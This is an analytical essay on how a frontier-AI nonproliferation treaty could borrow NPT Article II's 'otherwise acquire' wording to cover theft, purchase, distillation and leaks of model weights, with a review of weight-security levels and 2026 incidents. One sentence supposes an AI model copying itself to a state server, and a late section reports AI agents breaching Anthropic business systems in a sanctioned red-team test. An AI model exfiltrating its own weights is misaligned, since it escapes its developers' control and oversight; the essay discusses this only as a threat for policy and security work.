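# Banning the acquisition of frontier AI models: what "otherwise acquire" would have to cover

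## What NPT Article II forbids, and what there is to acquire in an AI model

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have promised to do without nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026). A party counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I lists what the nuclear-weapon states may not hand over, and Article II lists what the other parties may not get.

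States could try a similar bargain for artificial intelligence, though no such treaty is in force. Some states, the forgoing states, would promise to forgo frontier models, meaning AI models above whatever line the agreement draws. The holder states would be those where such models may lawfully exist. The central promise would be not to build a frontier model, but a forgoing state could keep that promise and still get one by buying it or having its intelligence service copy it. The state would therefore also have to promise not to get a model in other ways. Article II addresses the same problem for nuclear weapons, in good part through the words "otherwise acquire".

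### Three undertakings in one sentence

Under Article II, which the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces in full, a non-nuclear-weapon state makes three promises. It will not receive nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over either, directly or indirectly, "from any transferor whatsoever". It will not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such weapons or devices. It also will not seek or receive "any assistance in the manufacture" of them.

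The language of Articles I and II of the NPT is directive, but less clear than it looks. The treaty does not define "transfer", "control", "manufacture" or "acquire", so readers have had to work out what each means from the negotiations and from ordinary usage. Norman Wulf, who ran US policy on the NPT from 1998 to 2002, nonetheless praises the two articles' "clear directive language" in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today, and contrasts it with the hedged articles on peaceful uses and disarmament.

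The ban on receiving a transfer covers a very wide range of givers. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), a three-volume history by a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, takes "any transferor whatsoever" to include states, groups of states, companies and private persons, inside the treaty or outside it. Switzerland understood "indirectly" to mean supply through a third state. The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later gave much the same explanation, saying the word was there to stop evasion through an intermediary that had not joined the treaty.

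*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) suggests that the drafters may have mentioned "control" separately to cover a case where control passes but the weapon stays where it is. The long dispute over US nuclear weapons on allied soil is about the meaning of this word and of "transfer". Shaker adopts a definition by the lawyer Eric Stein, under which a nuclear-weapon state may not give up physical custody of its weapons, allow access that would let somebody else take them away, or give up the final decision to fire them.

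The difficulty with "manufacture" is deciding where it begins. Alva Myrdal, speaking for Sweden, compared making a bomb to climbing a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought a ban on final assembly would come very late, and a ban on laboratory research would be intrusive and hard to check. The United States declined to define the term fully and offered a test of purpose instead. Evidence that an activity was aimed at an explosive device would tend to show a breach, as would an experimental prototype or components with no other use. Uranium enrichment for a peaceful programme would be permissible if it was under international safeguards. Anyone drafting a ban on training frontier models faces the same question of where to draw the line, since obtaining chips and data are early steps towards a model.

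### What "otherwise acquire" adds

A state could get a nuclear weapon that it did not make and that nobody gave or sold to it. It could steal one, seize one from a foreign garrison on its own soil, or recover one from the sea after an aircraft crash. The ban on manufacture does not cover these cases, and the ban on receiving a transfer fits them poorly, since a transfer "from" a "transferor" suggests that somebody hands the weapon over. On this reading, "otherwise acquire" covers every way of getting a weapon that involves neither manufacture nor a willing giver, and theft is the clearest example.

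That is an inference from the structure of the sentence, and the negotiating record gives it little support. Shaker has separate headings for transfer, control, manufacture and assistance, but none for "otherwise acquire". The closest he reports to a comment on that phrase is a Polish delegate's remark in August 1967 that "any", "whatsoever" and "otherwise" leave no room for exceptions. Three months later Switzerland gave the American and Soviet chairmen its interpretation of the whole phrase "manufacture or otherwise acquire", but this also concerned manufacture, since it said that the phrase does not cover uranium mining, enrichment and similar activities when their purpose is civil.

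The negotiating history explains the silence. According to Selezneva (2025), *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, the two superpowers spent their effort on a planned NATO nuclear force and on whether West Germany would obtain American weapons through it. That dispute, which held up the talks for almost three years, was about transfers between allies and had little to do with theft.

Later drafters treated acquiring and receiving as different things. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reproduces the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, which has "otherwise acquire" in one subparagraph and receipt of a transfer in another. Ireland's law implementing that treaty, the Irish Statute Book's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019* (2019), makes them separate offences and defines a transfer as physical movement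 or the passing of title or control. This is mild evidence, since the drafters may have copied an old formula without considering why it has two parts.

"Otherwise acquire" can also be read more widely, to mean getting a weapon in any way other than making it, including by gift or purchase. The phrase would then overlap with the ban on receiving a transfer. Under the NPT, the choice of reading makes no practical difference, because a buyer is in breach either way. It matters when someone uses the phrase without the rest of Article II.

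### Where the phrase came from

The wording goes back to a campaign by Ireland at the United Nations. Shaker prints the resolution that the General Assembly adopted in December 1960 by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions, including the United States. It called on states without nuclear weapons to refrain, voluntarily and temporarily, from making them and "from otherwise attempting to acquire them". A year later the Assembly unanimously adopted a new Irish text, which diplomats came to call the Irish Resolution. It asked for a treaty in which states without nuclear weapons would undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire control of such weapons".

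The second version added the word "control". Shaker cites an explanation by E.L.M. Burns, who led Canada's disarmament delegation, that the word allowed the United States to vote for the text and still share the use of some weapons with its allies. Under the American disarmament programme of September 1961, states without nuclear weapons would not "attempt to obtain control of such weapons belonging to other States". This is about as close as any of these early documents comes to describing seizure.

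Rival American and Soviet drafts followed in 1965, and the Soviet draft expressly banned making weapons on another state's territory. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical texts with the articles in their final form. The word "control" had moved into the ban on receiving a transfer, and the object of "otherwise acquire" was now the weapon itself.

Article II omits the word "attempting", which appeared in the 1960 resolution. A failed theft would have gone against that resolution, but it does not obviously breach Article II, which forbids acquiring a weapon but not trying to acquire one, except by seeking help with manufacture.

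The phrase also appears in later treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the United Nations text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have nearly the same list. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the chemical convention prohibits every party "from obtaining chemical weapons through any means".

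This is the best authority for reading "otherwise acquire" as a catch-all that forbids a result however a state brings it about. But it is one government's view, and it concerns the whole subparagraph, which also covers production, stockpiling and transfer, so we cannot tell how far the Americans meant "any means" to describe "otherwise acquire" in particular. The chemical list also bans giving weapons to others but, unlike Article II, does not separately ban receiving them, which helps to explain the wide reading. If "otherwise acquire" did not cover purchases and gifts there, nothing in the list would cover them until the recipient began to stockpile or retain the weapons. A drafter who borrows the phrase from the chemical convention therefore needs the wide reading, but one who borrows all of Article II does not.

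### The holder's duty

Article I sets the corresponding obligations for nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state in any way to manufacture or otherwise acquire them.

Articles I and II do not quite mirror each other. Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to help with any kind of acquisition, but the only help Article II forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to seek is help with manufacture. Read literally, a non-nuclear-weapon state that asks another government to help it steal a warhead does not break Article II until it has the warhead. If the government that helps is a nuclear-weapon state, it breaks Article I by helping. Shaker points to another gap. Non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive help, but nothing in the two articles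 literally stops them from helping a state outside the treaty.

Article I also does not address carelessness. During the talks Egypt, then the United Arab Republic, warned that weapons or assistance could pass to others through omission, negligence or accident. Article I as adopted has no express duty to guard the weapons, although Stein's definition of control partly supplies one by barring access that would let somebody take them away. The omission has been tolerable for warheads, because governments guard them closely for their own reasons and they are hard to lose, but an AI model is much easier to lose.

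### How developers make and keep a frontier model

A finished model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A comparatively short program uses them to compute what is likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers produce the weights in two stages.

Pre-training starts with the model's weights set to random numbers. The model is then run over an enormous body of text, split into pieces of words called tokens. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight in use slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The usual estimate of the computation required is six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for each weight in use.

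Take an invented model with a trillion weights, of which a tenth come into play for any one token, and give it 20 trillion tokens of text. The run then needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

One Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a unit for counting AI hardware, might manage $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would perform about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in five weeks, and frontier training runs are larger than that.

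A model fresh from pre-training is good at continuing text but rather poor at following instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights afterwards. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, which is a form of fine-tuning. It may also give the model problems, such as programming tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of a model's practical skill comes from this stage, so measuring pre-training alone can understate the finished model's capability.

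Training produces a set of files. At two bytes per weight, the invented model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it, the weights must be loaded into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 25 chips can just hold the model. A working system needs a few more, though rounding the weights to fewer digits reduces the number. Making the model took ten thousand chips and five weeks, while running a copy takes about two dozen chips, which makes acquiring a model much more attractive than building one. But serving millions of people, or keeping thousands of copies at work on research, again takes data centres full of chips, so a state that has the weights but few chips can do less with them than it may expect.

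Most people who use the strongest models have only hosted access. They send a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own chips and returns the answer. The provider keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse some of them or close the account. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. People who download these open-weight models can run them without an account that the developer could close, and a developer who regrets the release cannot recall the copies.

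### A different kind of thing from a warhead

An inventory will show that a warhead has been stolen, but it won't show that a model's weights have been copied, because the holder still has the original. The theft may come to light only through computer logs or the behaviour of a suspiciously good model elsewhere. Nor can the thief convincingly give the model back, since nobody can show that no further copy exists.

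Model weights are files, so they can also cross a border through a cable, among a great deal of other traffic, with nothing for a customs officer or a radiation detector to find. A warhead is heavy, contains radioactive material, and has to cross in a vehicle.

A copy of a model is easy to alter. Rounding its numerical weights or training it a little further changes them, so the copy no longer matches the original exactly. Further training can also give it abilities that the original lacked. It is therefore possible to dispute whether a model on a state's servers is the forbidden model, a descendant of it, or an independent piece of work, whereas there is seldom any doubt about which object a state has acquired when that object is a bomb.

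Hosted access has no good nuclear counterpart either. Nobody rents out nuclear weapons, but a foreign ministry with a subscription can use a frontier model all day without having custody of anything. The NPT's references to weapons and control over them do not clearly settle whether such a customer has acquired something.

A forgoing state could get a frontier model, or the equivalent of one, in five main ways without training it from scratch at home. It could steal the weights by breaking into the holder's computers or recruiting an insider. It could buy, license or accept as a gift either the weights or hosted access to them. It could have the model trained in a data centre in another country, so that no forbidden training takes place on its own soil. It could use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, without access to the stronger model's weights.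 Or it could download an open-weight model that is below the agreed line and fine-tune it until it crosses that line.

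## Deciding what counts as acquiring a model

Anyone drafting a ban must first decide when a forgoing state counts as having acquired a frontier model. The question hardly arises with a warhead, because a state that has one can normally also move it and use it. Models are different because a data-centre company can store weights that it cannot read, and a subscriber can use a model without having its weights.

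### Four possible tests

A treaty could treat a state as having acquired a model when it holds a copy of the weights, controls a copy kept elsewhere, can use the model, or has any model of equal capability. The first three tests describe a state's relation to a model, while the fourth determines which models the ban covers. A finished clause needs to specify both the relations that count as acquisition and the models covered.

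The table compares the tests across the five routes. For holding, control and use, it assumes that the agreement identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them. For equal capability, it assumes that a state "has" any model it holds or controls.

| Test | Theft | Purchase | Training hosted abroad | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy | Yes | Weights yes, hosted access no | Once the files come home | Rarely | Rarely |
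| Controlling a copy | Yes | Weights yes, hosted access usually no | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Having use | Once the model runs | Hosted access yes, weights once they run | Once the model runs | While the state queries the stronger model | Rarely |
| Equal capability | Yes | Weights yes, hosted access no | Yes | If the new model is good enough | If the new model is good enough |

Most distillation and fine-tuning falls below a threshold based on computation because both can produce a strong model with much less new training than the original model needed.

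Holding a copy is the easiest of these to prove. An inspector has to find the files on equipment in the state's custody and show that they are the forbidden model or an altered version of it. But a test based on possession also covers a data-centre operator who stores an encrypted backup for a foreign developer, and police who have seized a thief's drive. An exception for people who cannot read the files, or who report and delete them, would exclude most such cases.

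The treaty also has to say whose copies count. During the NPT talks, Egypt wanted nuclear-weapon states to ensure that no company or private person under their jurisdiction took part in a prohibited act. The Soviet and American sponsors refused, and the Americans argued that US law already kept nuclear weapons work under government control. Shaker thinks a state would be responsible for such violations anyway under general international law. Companies make and hold most frontier models, so a drafter would do better to state this responsibility in the treaty.

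For nuclear weapons, Shaker takes control to mean custody plus the final decision to fire, and this definition carries over fairly well to AI models. The equivalents are being able to copy the model's files out and deciding which requests it answers. A state that trains a model in a rented foreign data centre and keeps the only passwords meets both conditions, while an ordinary subscriber meets neither. The test might also cover a state investment fund that owns most of a foreign developer and has never asked to see a model. To prove control, an inspector needs contracts, ownership records and lists of who has the passwords, and most of these will be in the other country.

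Having use of a model is the only test of acquisition that covers hosted access, but it would prohibit far too much of that access. A hospital that sent scans to a foreign model would put its government in breach, and few governments would sign a treaty on those terms. The test also has a gap, because a state that stole the weights and stored them for a crisis would be in compliance until it ran them. Evidence of hosted use is in the provider's logs, but an inspector would have to show that the accounts behind the requests belong to the forgoing state, which may be using a front company.

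A ban on any model of equal capability covers every way a state could obtain one. It also covers a university laboratory whose methods improve until its model reaches the banned level. A state's model could even reach that level without the state doing anything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that a new way of prompting could make an old model do much better on some critical test. They would have preferred to limit models by capability, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. After training, an inspector can test the model itself, though the two sides must agree on the tests and the state may hand over a weakened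 copy.

A limit on computation is easier to check, but the capability it allows changes over time. A cap on training computation would not by itself pause AI development, as Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes, because better data and algorithms would go on improving the models trained below it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for $n$ years, a capability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take only $10^{22}$ when

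$$3^{n} = \frac{10^{24}}{10^{22}} = 100, \qquad n = \frac{\log 100}{\log 3} \approx 4.2.$$

A model a hundred times too large for the limit today would therefore fit under it in a little over four years. The draft restricts research into better algorithms partly for this reason.

The most workable ban would probably forbid holding or controlling any model that exceeds either a computation limit or a capability limit. Inspectors could then rely on records of the training run where these exist and test the model where they do not. Hosted access would need a separate rule that does not cover the hospital.

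### Where the routes fall under Article II

Purchase and theft fit Article II's three undertakings fairly easily. Buying the weights is receiving a transfer, and stealing them comes under "otherwise acquire". Hosted access fits badly unless the treaty defines control to include it. Training a model abroad is manufacture on another state's territory, and the company that rents out the chips is assisting in it. If the host later agrees to release the weights and the state brings them home, that may also be a transfer.

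Distillation partly fits all three undertakings. The state trains a new model on its own chips, which looks like manufacture. It also looks like acquisition, because much of the new model's capability comes from the stronger model. And the stronger model's provider supplied the answers used in training, which is a kind of assistance, though an unwilling one if the state broke the provider's terms to collect them.

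A state that distils a frontier model has a defence whether the treaty treats distillation as manufacture, acquisition or assistance. If it is manufacture, whether the state broke the ban depends on the size of the training run, which may be small. If it is acquisition, the state can reply that it never had any of the original weights. If it is assistance, the state can use a gap that goes back to the NPT talks. Shaker reports that the American draft, as amended in March 1966, also banned help with preparations for manufacture, and that the final treaty leaves this out. He concludes that a non-nuclear-weapon state may receive help with activities that fall short of manufacture. Under the same wording, a state could buy a ready-made collection of a frontier model's answers and maintain that it was only preparing for manufacture.

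A broad reading of "assistance", by contrast, would cover too much. Shaker notes that almost any nuclear cooperation could help a weapons programme. Similarly, almost any work by a frontier model, even fixing bugs in training code, could help build another one.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that the state may lawfully download, because the model is below the ban's threshold. Its developer published it for everybody, so it is odd to call publication assistance to one state in particular. If any verb in the ban covers the further training, it is "manufacture", but most of the making happened before the state was involved. The forbidden model exists only at the end of that training, and it is made from materials that anyone may have. For both distillation and fine-tuning, then, the definition of a forbidden model matters more than the choice of verb.

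### When acquisition is complete

One draft of the NPT would have banned even preparing to make nuclear weapons, which led Alva Myrdal to ask which stage of manufacture the treaty should block. She found fault with choosing either the first stage or the last, and asked whether the negotiators could find "a middle link" on which to focus the prohibition. Acquiring a model also has stages. For a stolen model, they are roughly the break-in, the download, the decryption of the files if the developer stored them encrypted, the first run, and regular use.

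The download is the best candidate for the middle link. It is the last step the holder has a chance of detecting, since the files have to leave its network, and nobody can reliably undo it. Downloading encrypted files should count even if the state has no key and cannot use them, because it may get the key years later. Similarly, a state that stole a locked warhead would have acquired it even if it could not fire it.

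Decryption happens on the thief's own computer and need not leave any trace outside it. Running the model for the first time takes a couple of dozen chips, which an inspector might notice, but a ban that applies only at that point comes about as late as the ban on final assembly that Myrdal thought insufficient. Scher and colleagues think it is also much easier to verify whether anybody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

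A state that trains the model itself, at home or abroad, may never download anything forbidden. If the limit is an amount of computation, the model crosses it at a definite moment. The ten thousand H100s of the earlier example would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP on the third day. If the limit is a capability, nobody knows when the model crossed it until somebody runs the tests. In both cases the state already has the weights by then, so the treaty should block an earlier step, such as the start of an undeclared run. Scher and colleagues do this in their draft, which requires a state to report any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it begins and to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

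William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the American purpose test for the US Senate in 1968. Under this test, an activity is judged by its purpose rather than by whether it has reached a particular step. He added that safeguards would not settle whether an activity complied with the treaty, though they would help to allay suspicion.

His test suits the early steps of theft and distillation. There are few innocent explanations for paying an insider at a developer, or for using thousands of false accounts to send a provider systematically varied questions. The test works less well for training, because a health ministry and an army may want the same model, whereas a power station and a bomb are different products. The relevant purpose therefore has to be getting a model above the line, whatever the state intends to do with it.

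Scher and colleagues presume a developer's purpose instead of investigating it. Under their Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the agreed limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore do not have to prove motive, which they could seldom do. But the presumption applies to development, so it does not help against a state that copies a finished model.

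### What the published drafts forbid

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the published texts discussed here, and it shows how easily a ban on building AI can fail to cover acquiring it. Its Article I bars parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or seeking to, "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that the article follows Article I of the NPT, which is the nuclear-weapon states' promise. The NPT article contains the words "otherwise acquire", but the AI draft has no equivalent. "By any means" applies only to developing and deploying, so a state that stole a superintelligence and kept it in storage could argue that it had done neither, though the other parties would no doubt reply that it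 was seeking to deploy one.

The operative limits are three amounts of computation:

- Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the draft prohibits post-training, which it defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, it prohibits training altogether, apart from exceptions that the coalition's technical body may authorize.

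The top limit is below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that the commentary gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. "Training run" covers any process that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method, including distillation and fine-tuning. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition could leave distillation off that list, but smaller runs need no approval.

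Articles IV to VIII regulate training, research, and the location, production, and use of chips. Neither they nor the later articles forbid a party to possess weights. Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations such as concealed chips and prohibited training, but it does not mention stolen models. Article XII authorizes sabotage and military action against those who develop or deploy superintelligence. Under Article XIII, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner allows it, but this is a safeguard on the coalition's own testing of models rather than a general ban on theft.

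Article XV comes closest, because it requires a state that withdraws to help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy systems above the thresholds. The state must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but the article doesn't mention deleting weights. The state could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold the hypothetical trillion-weight model from earlier if the state rounded the weights to one byte each.

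The omission makes sense given the draft's aim. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, and if nobody builds one, there is none to steal. They also intend to let people keep running existing models, and they count between 50 and 100 above the top limit as of mid-2025. The omission becomes a problem if a drafter borrows the text for a bargain between holder and forgoing states, because a forgoing state could then steal a holder's model and run it in a declared facility without clearly breaking any article. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related draft with a different governing body. It has the same thresholds and the same pair of verbs, so it is not independent evidence of how drafters view acquisition.

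*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes much closer to a ban on having a model. Each party would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Stealing a model, buying one or training one abroad would all lead to possession or use, and so would an ordinary subscription to a model above that limit. The draft also lists withdrawing hosted access as one way to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

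Two weaknesses remain in Miotti's text. First, the limit depends on the computation required to develop a system, and the draft does not specify whether a distilled model's total includes the computation used to train the stronger model it was distilled from. If it does not, a good distilled model may be lawful. Second, a separate paragraph bans the most dangerous systems, human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever their size, but it covers only their "development and use", not the broader list of verbs that applies to models above the limit. If somebody trained such a system below the limit, another state could buy and store it without breaking either paragraph.

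In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose that regulators focus on a model's weights and training record instead of on hardware. A ban on acquisition should do the same, because a training record would expose a distilled or fine-tuned model that a limit on computation misses, as long as the state cannot forge the record.

### Whether a state can promise not to have a file

Li and colleagues call the NPT and similar frameworks "structurally ineffective in the digital age". One argument for this view is that nonproliferation depends on scarcity, and a file that anyone can copy does not stay scarce. After a single leak, a promise not to acquire the model would restrain only those who chose to keep it. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they think it is infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

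Nonproliferation policy has dealt with things that can be copied from the beginning. A bomb design is information, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons unless a government commission released it. The ban on assistance in manufacture in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would naturally cover a set of drawings as well as a box of parts. Such secrets do leak, but a promise not to seek them is still useful because it makes possession a breach, so other states can act when they discover a copy, even years later.

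The comparison is imperfect, because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, while model weights are very nearly the finished product. The weights still need chips to run, and inspectors can count chips. This constraint hampers large-scale use, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a state that wants only one or two copies, for instance to look for flaws in its neighbours' software.

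Scarcity also lasts longer for some models than for others. A model that its developer keeps on a few guarded clusters is scarce until somebody steals or publishes it. The developer's choice therefore matters, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. The copying objection succeeds against a promise not to have a model that anyone can download, because a treaty can at most restrict further training of such a model. The objection is much weaker for closely held models, provided that the states holding them promise to guard the weights.

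## Theft and leaks of model weights

A ban on transfers does not cover the theft of a model's weights, because nobody agrees to hand them over. A state that steals weights also skips the training run, which most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on.

The victim still has its own copy and may be slow to notice the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts and notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. By then the stolen model may be out of date, but the state that stole it will have had the use of it while it was current.

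### Wording that covers more than spies

Any clause that forbids a state to acquire a model covers an intelligence service breaking into a developer's network to take one. But the word "theft" is too narrow to cover every way of acquiring weights without the holder's consent. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. A government could also pass a law requiring a data centre on its soil to hand over a foreign developer's files, and then deny that it had stolen anything. A clause on acquisition "without the holder's consent" would rule out that defence.

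A company may steal model weights. The US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files of AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies based in China. If an employee similarly took weights for companies in a forgoing state, that state's government could say it had neither asked for the files nor seen them. Besides making states responsible for their companies, the treaty should therefore count a government's own first use of a stolen copy as a new acquisition, because the government could not claim ignorance from then on.

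Thieves might sell a stolen model to a state. If they sold a nuclear weapon, the state would probably be receiving a transfer under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), since Shaker takes "any transferor whatsoever" to include private persons. But an AI agreement may define a transfer as a handover made with the rightful holder's consent, in which case the ban on acquisition would have to cover sales by thieves. The ban should also cover a state that leaves the model with the thieves and decides what they run on it, because the state then controls a copy without holding one.

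Article II does not forbid failed attempts to acquire a weapon, but a ban on acquiring AI models should. Whoever holds the weights is more likely to catch an intruder who is still looking for them than one who has already taken them, so the available evidence will often be of an attempt.

### Leaked copies that nobody asked for

RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, counted at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Meta announced its LLaMA models in early 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week of the announcement, somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks made complete,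 working weights public. In each case someone with permission to have the files passed them on, so no break-in was required.

A forgoing state has fairly clearly acquired a leaked model if an analyst in one of its ministries downloads it, because downloading is a deliberate act. The case is less clear when the state has done nothing. A stranger might post a drive to one of its embassies or upload the files to a state university's server. An AI model might even copy itself there. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on the protection of AI data centres, argues that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat.

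It would be unfair to treat a state as in breach as soon as stolen or leaked weights reach it, but it should not be allowed to keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with the similar problem of existing stocks by forbidding its parties to "retain" weapons as well as to acquire them. An AI treaty could also ban retention and allow a short period, perhaps a few days from discovery, in which the state must report the copy and then delete it. The report has to come first so that inspectors can record what the files are and trace where they came from. Police who need a copy as evidence could hold it under seal with the inspectors' agreement.

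The duty is useful even though nobody can prove that every copy is gone, because a state that fails to report a copy cannot later claim that it got the copy by accident. Without such a duty, a state could steal a model, have a criminal group publish it, and say that it had merely downloaded what everyone else was downloading. Criminals could realistically publish a stolen model even without a state's involvement. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on developers' safety claims, gives this risk as the main reason for protecting current models against criminal groups.

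After a leak on the scale of Meta's, a treaty should require reports only from government bodies, AI developers and the operators of large data centres, because it cannot sensibly require one from everyone with a copy. Each state should also stop websites on its territory from hosting the files. Deciding what people may do with weights that have already leaked to the public is much the same problem as deciding what they may do with models that developers publish on purpose.

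### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's study proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Developers and their critics still use these levels to assess security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Monitoring of every copy of the weights on the network |
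| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | Possibly complete disconnection from outside networks |

The last example comes from Thiergart, who also treats it as an open question whether a developer could go on serving customers at SL5.

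A ban on acquisition by states needs at least SL4, since SL3 is not designed to stop an intelligence agency. Developers have not been close to SL4. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. Researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on developers' internal models, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. By February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had limited how much data could leave its network, but it enforced those limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

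These are outsiders' estimates, and Thiergart says that no laboratory publishes its level. The companies' own policies show more about their intentions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, covers twelve companies and finds that weight security is a common element. But the promises differ in strength. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found only one company, Anthropic, that said at the time that it wanted to protect its weights against states. Google DeepMind's plans at that point stopped at SL4.

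The same essay argues that assurance would require SL5, but that even a careful company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals are setting the pace. This is a good argument for putting the standard in a treaty, since no developer would fall behind by complying if every holder state had to impose the same level. Thiergart thinks industry and government would have to build SL5 together anyway, and lists burdens that companies will resist, such as slow security clearances and strict rules on who may know what.

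### Three incidents in 2026

In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, they used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This was unauthorised use of a model on its owner's servers, so a ban on holding or controlling weights would not cover it, although a rule on hosted access might.

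On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recording device behind the television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company traced it to one of its engineers and told the FBI, which arrested the engineer on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with the recordings.

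Eavesdropping can reveal a method for training a model, but could hardly capture a terabyte of weights. In a follow-up to its 2024 study, RAND finds such insights harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state that stole a developer's methods would still have to train a model, so the treaty's ban on building one should apply. It is doubtful that the state also received "assistance" under Article II's wording, since a victim of eavesdropping has not assisted anyone. A drafter who wants to cover stolen methods therefore has to mention them explicitly.

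Later in October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes this as a test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT and, by Cathedral's account, reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to those systems but said the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

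The two companies still dispute how serious the intrusion was. If Anthropic's account is right, the barriers between its office software and its weights held throughout the test. But a test of under 12 hours by a startup is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could do in a year. Internal messages can also help an attacker work out whom to bribe or impersonate.

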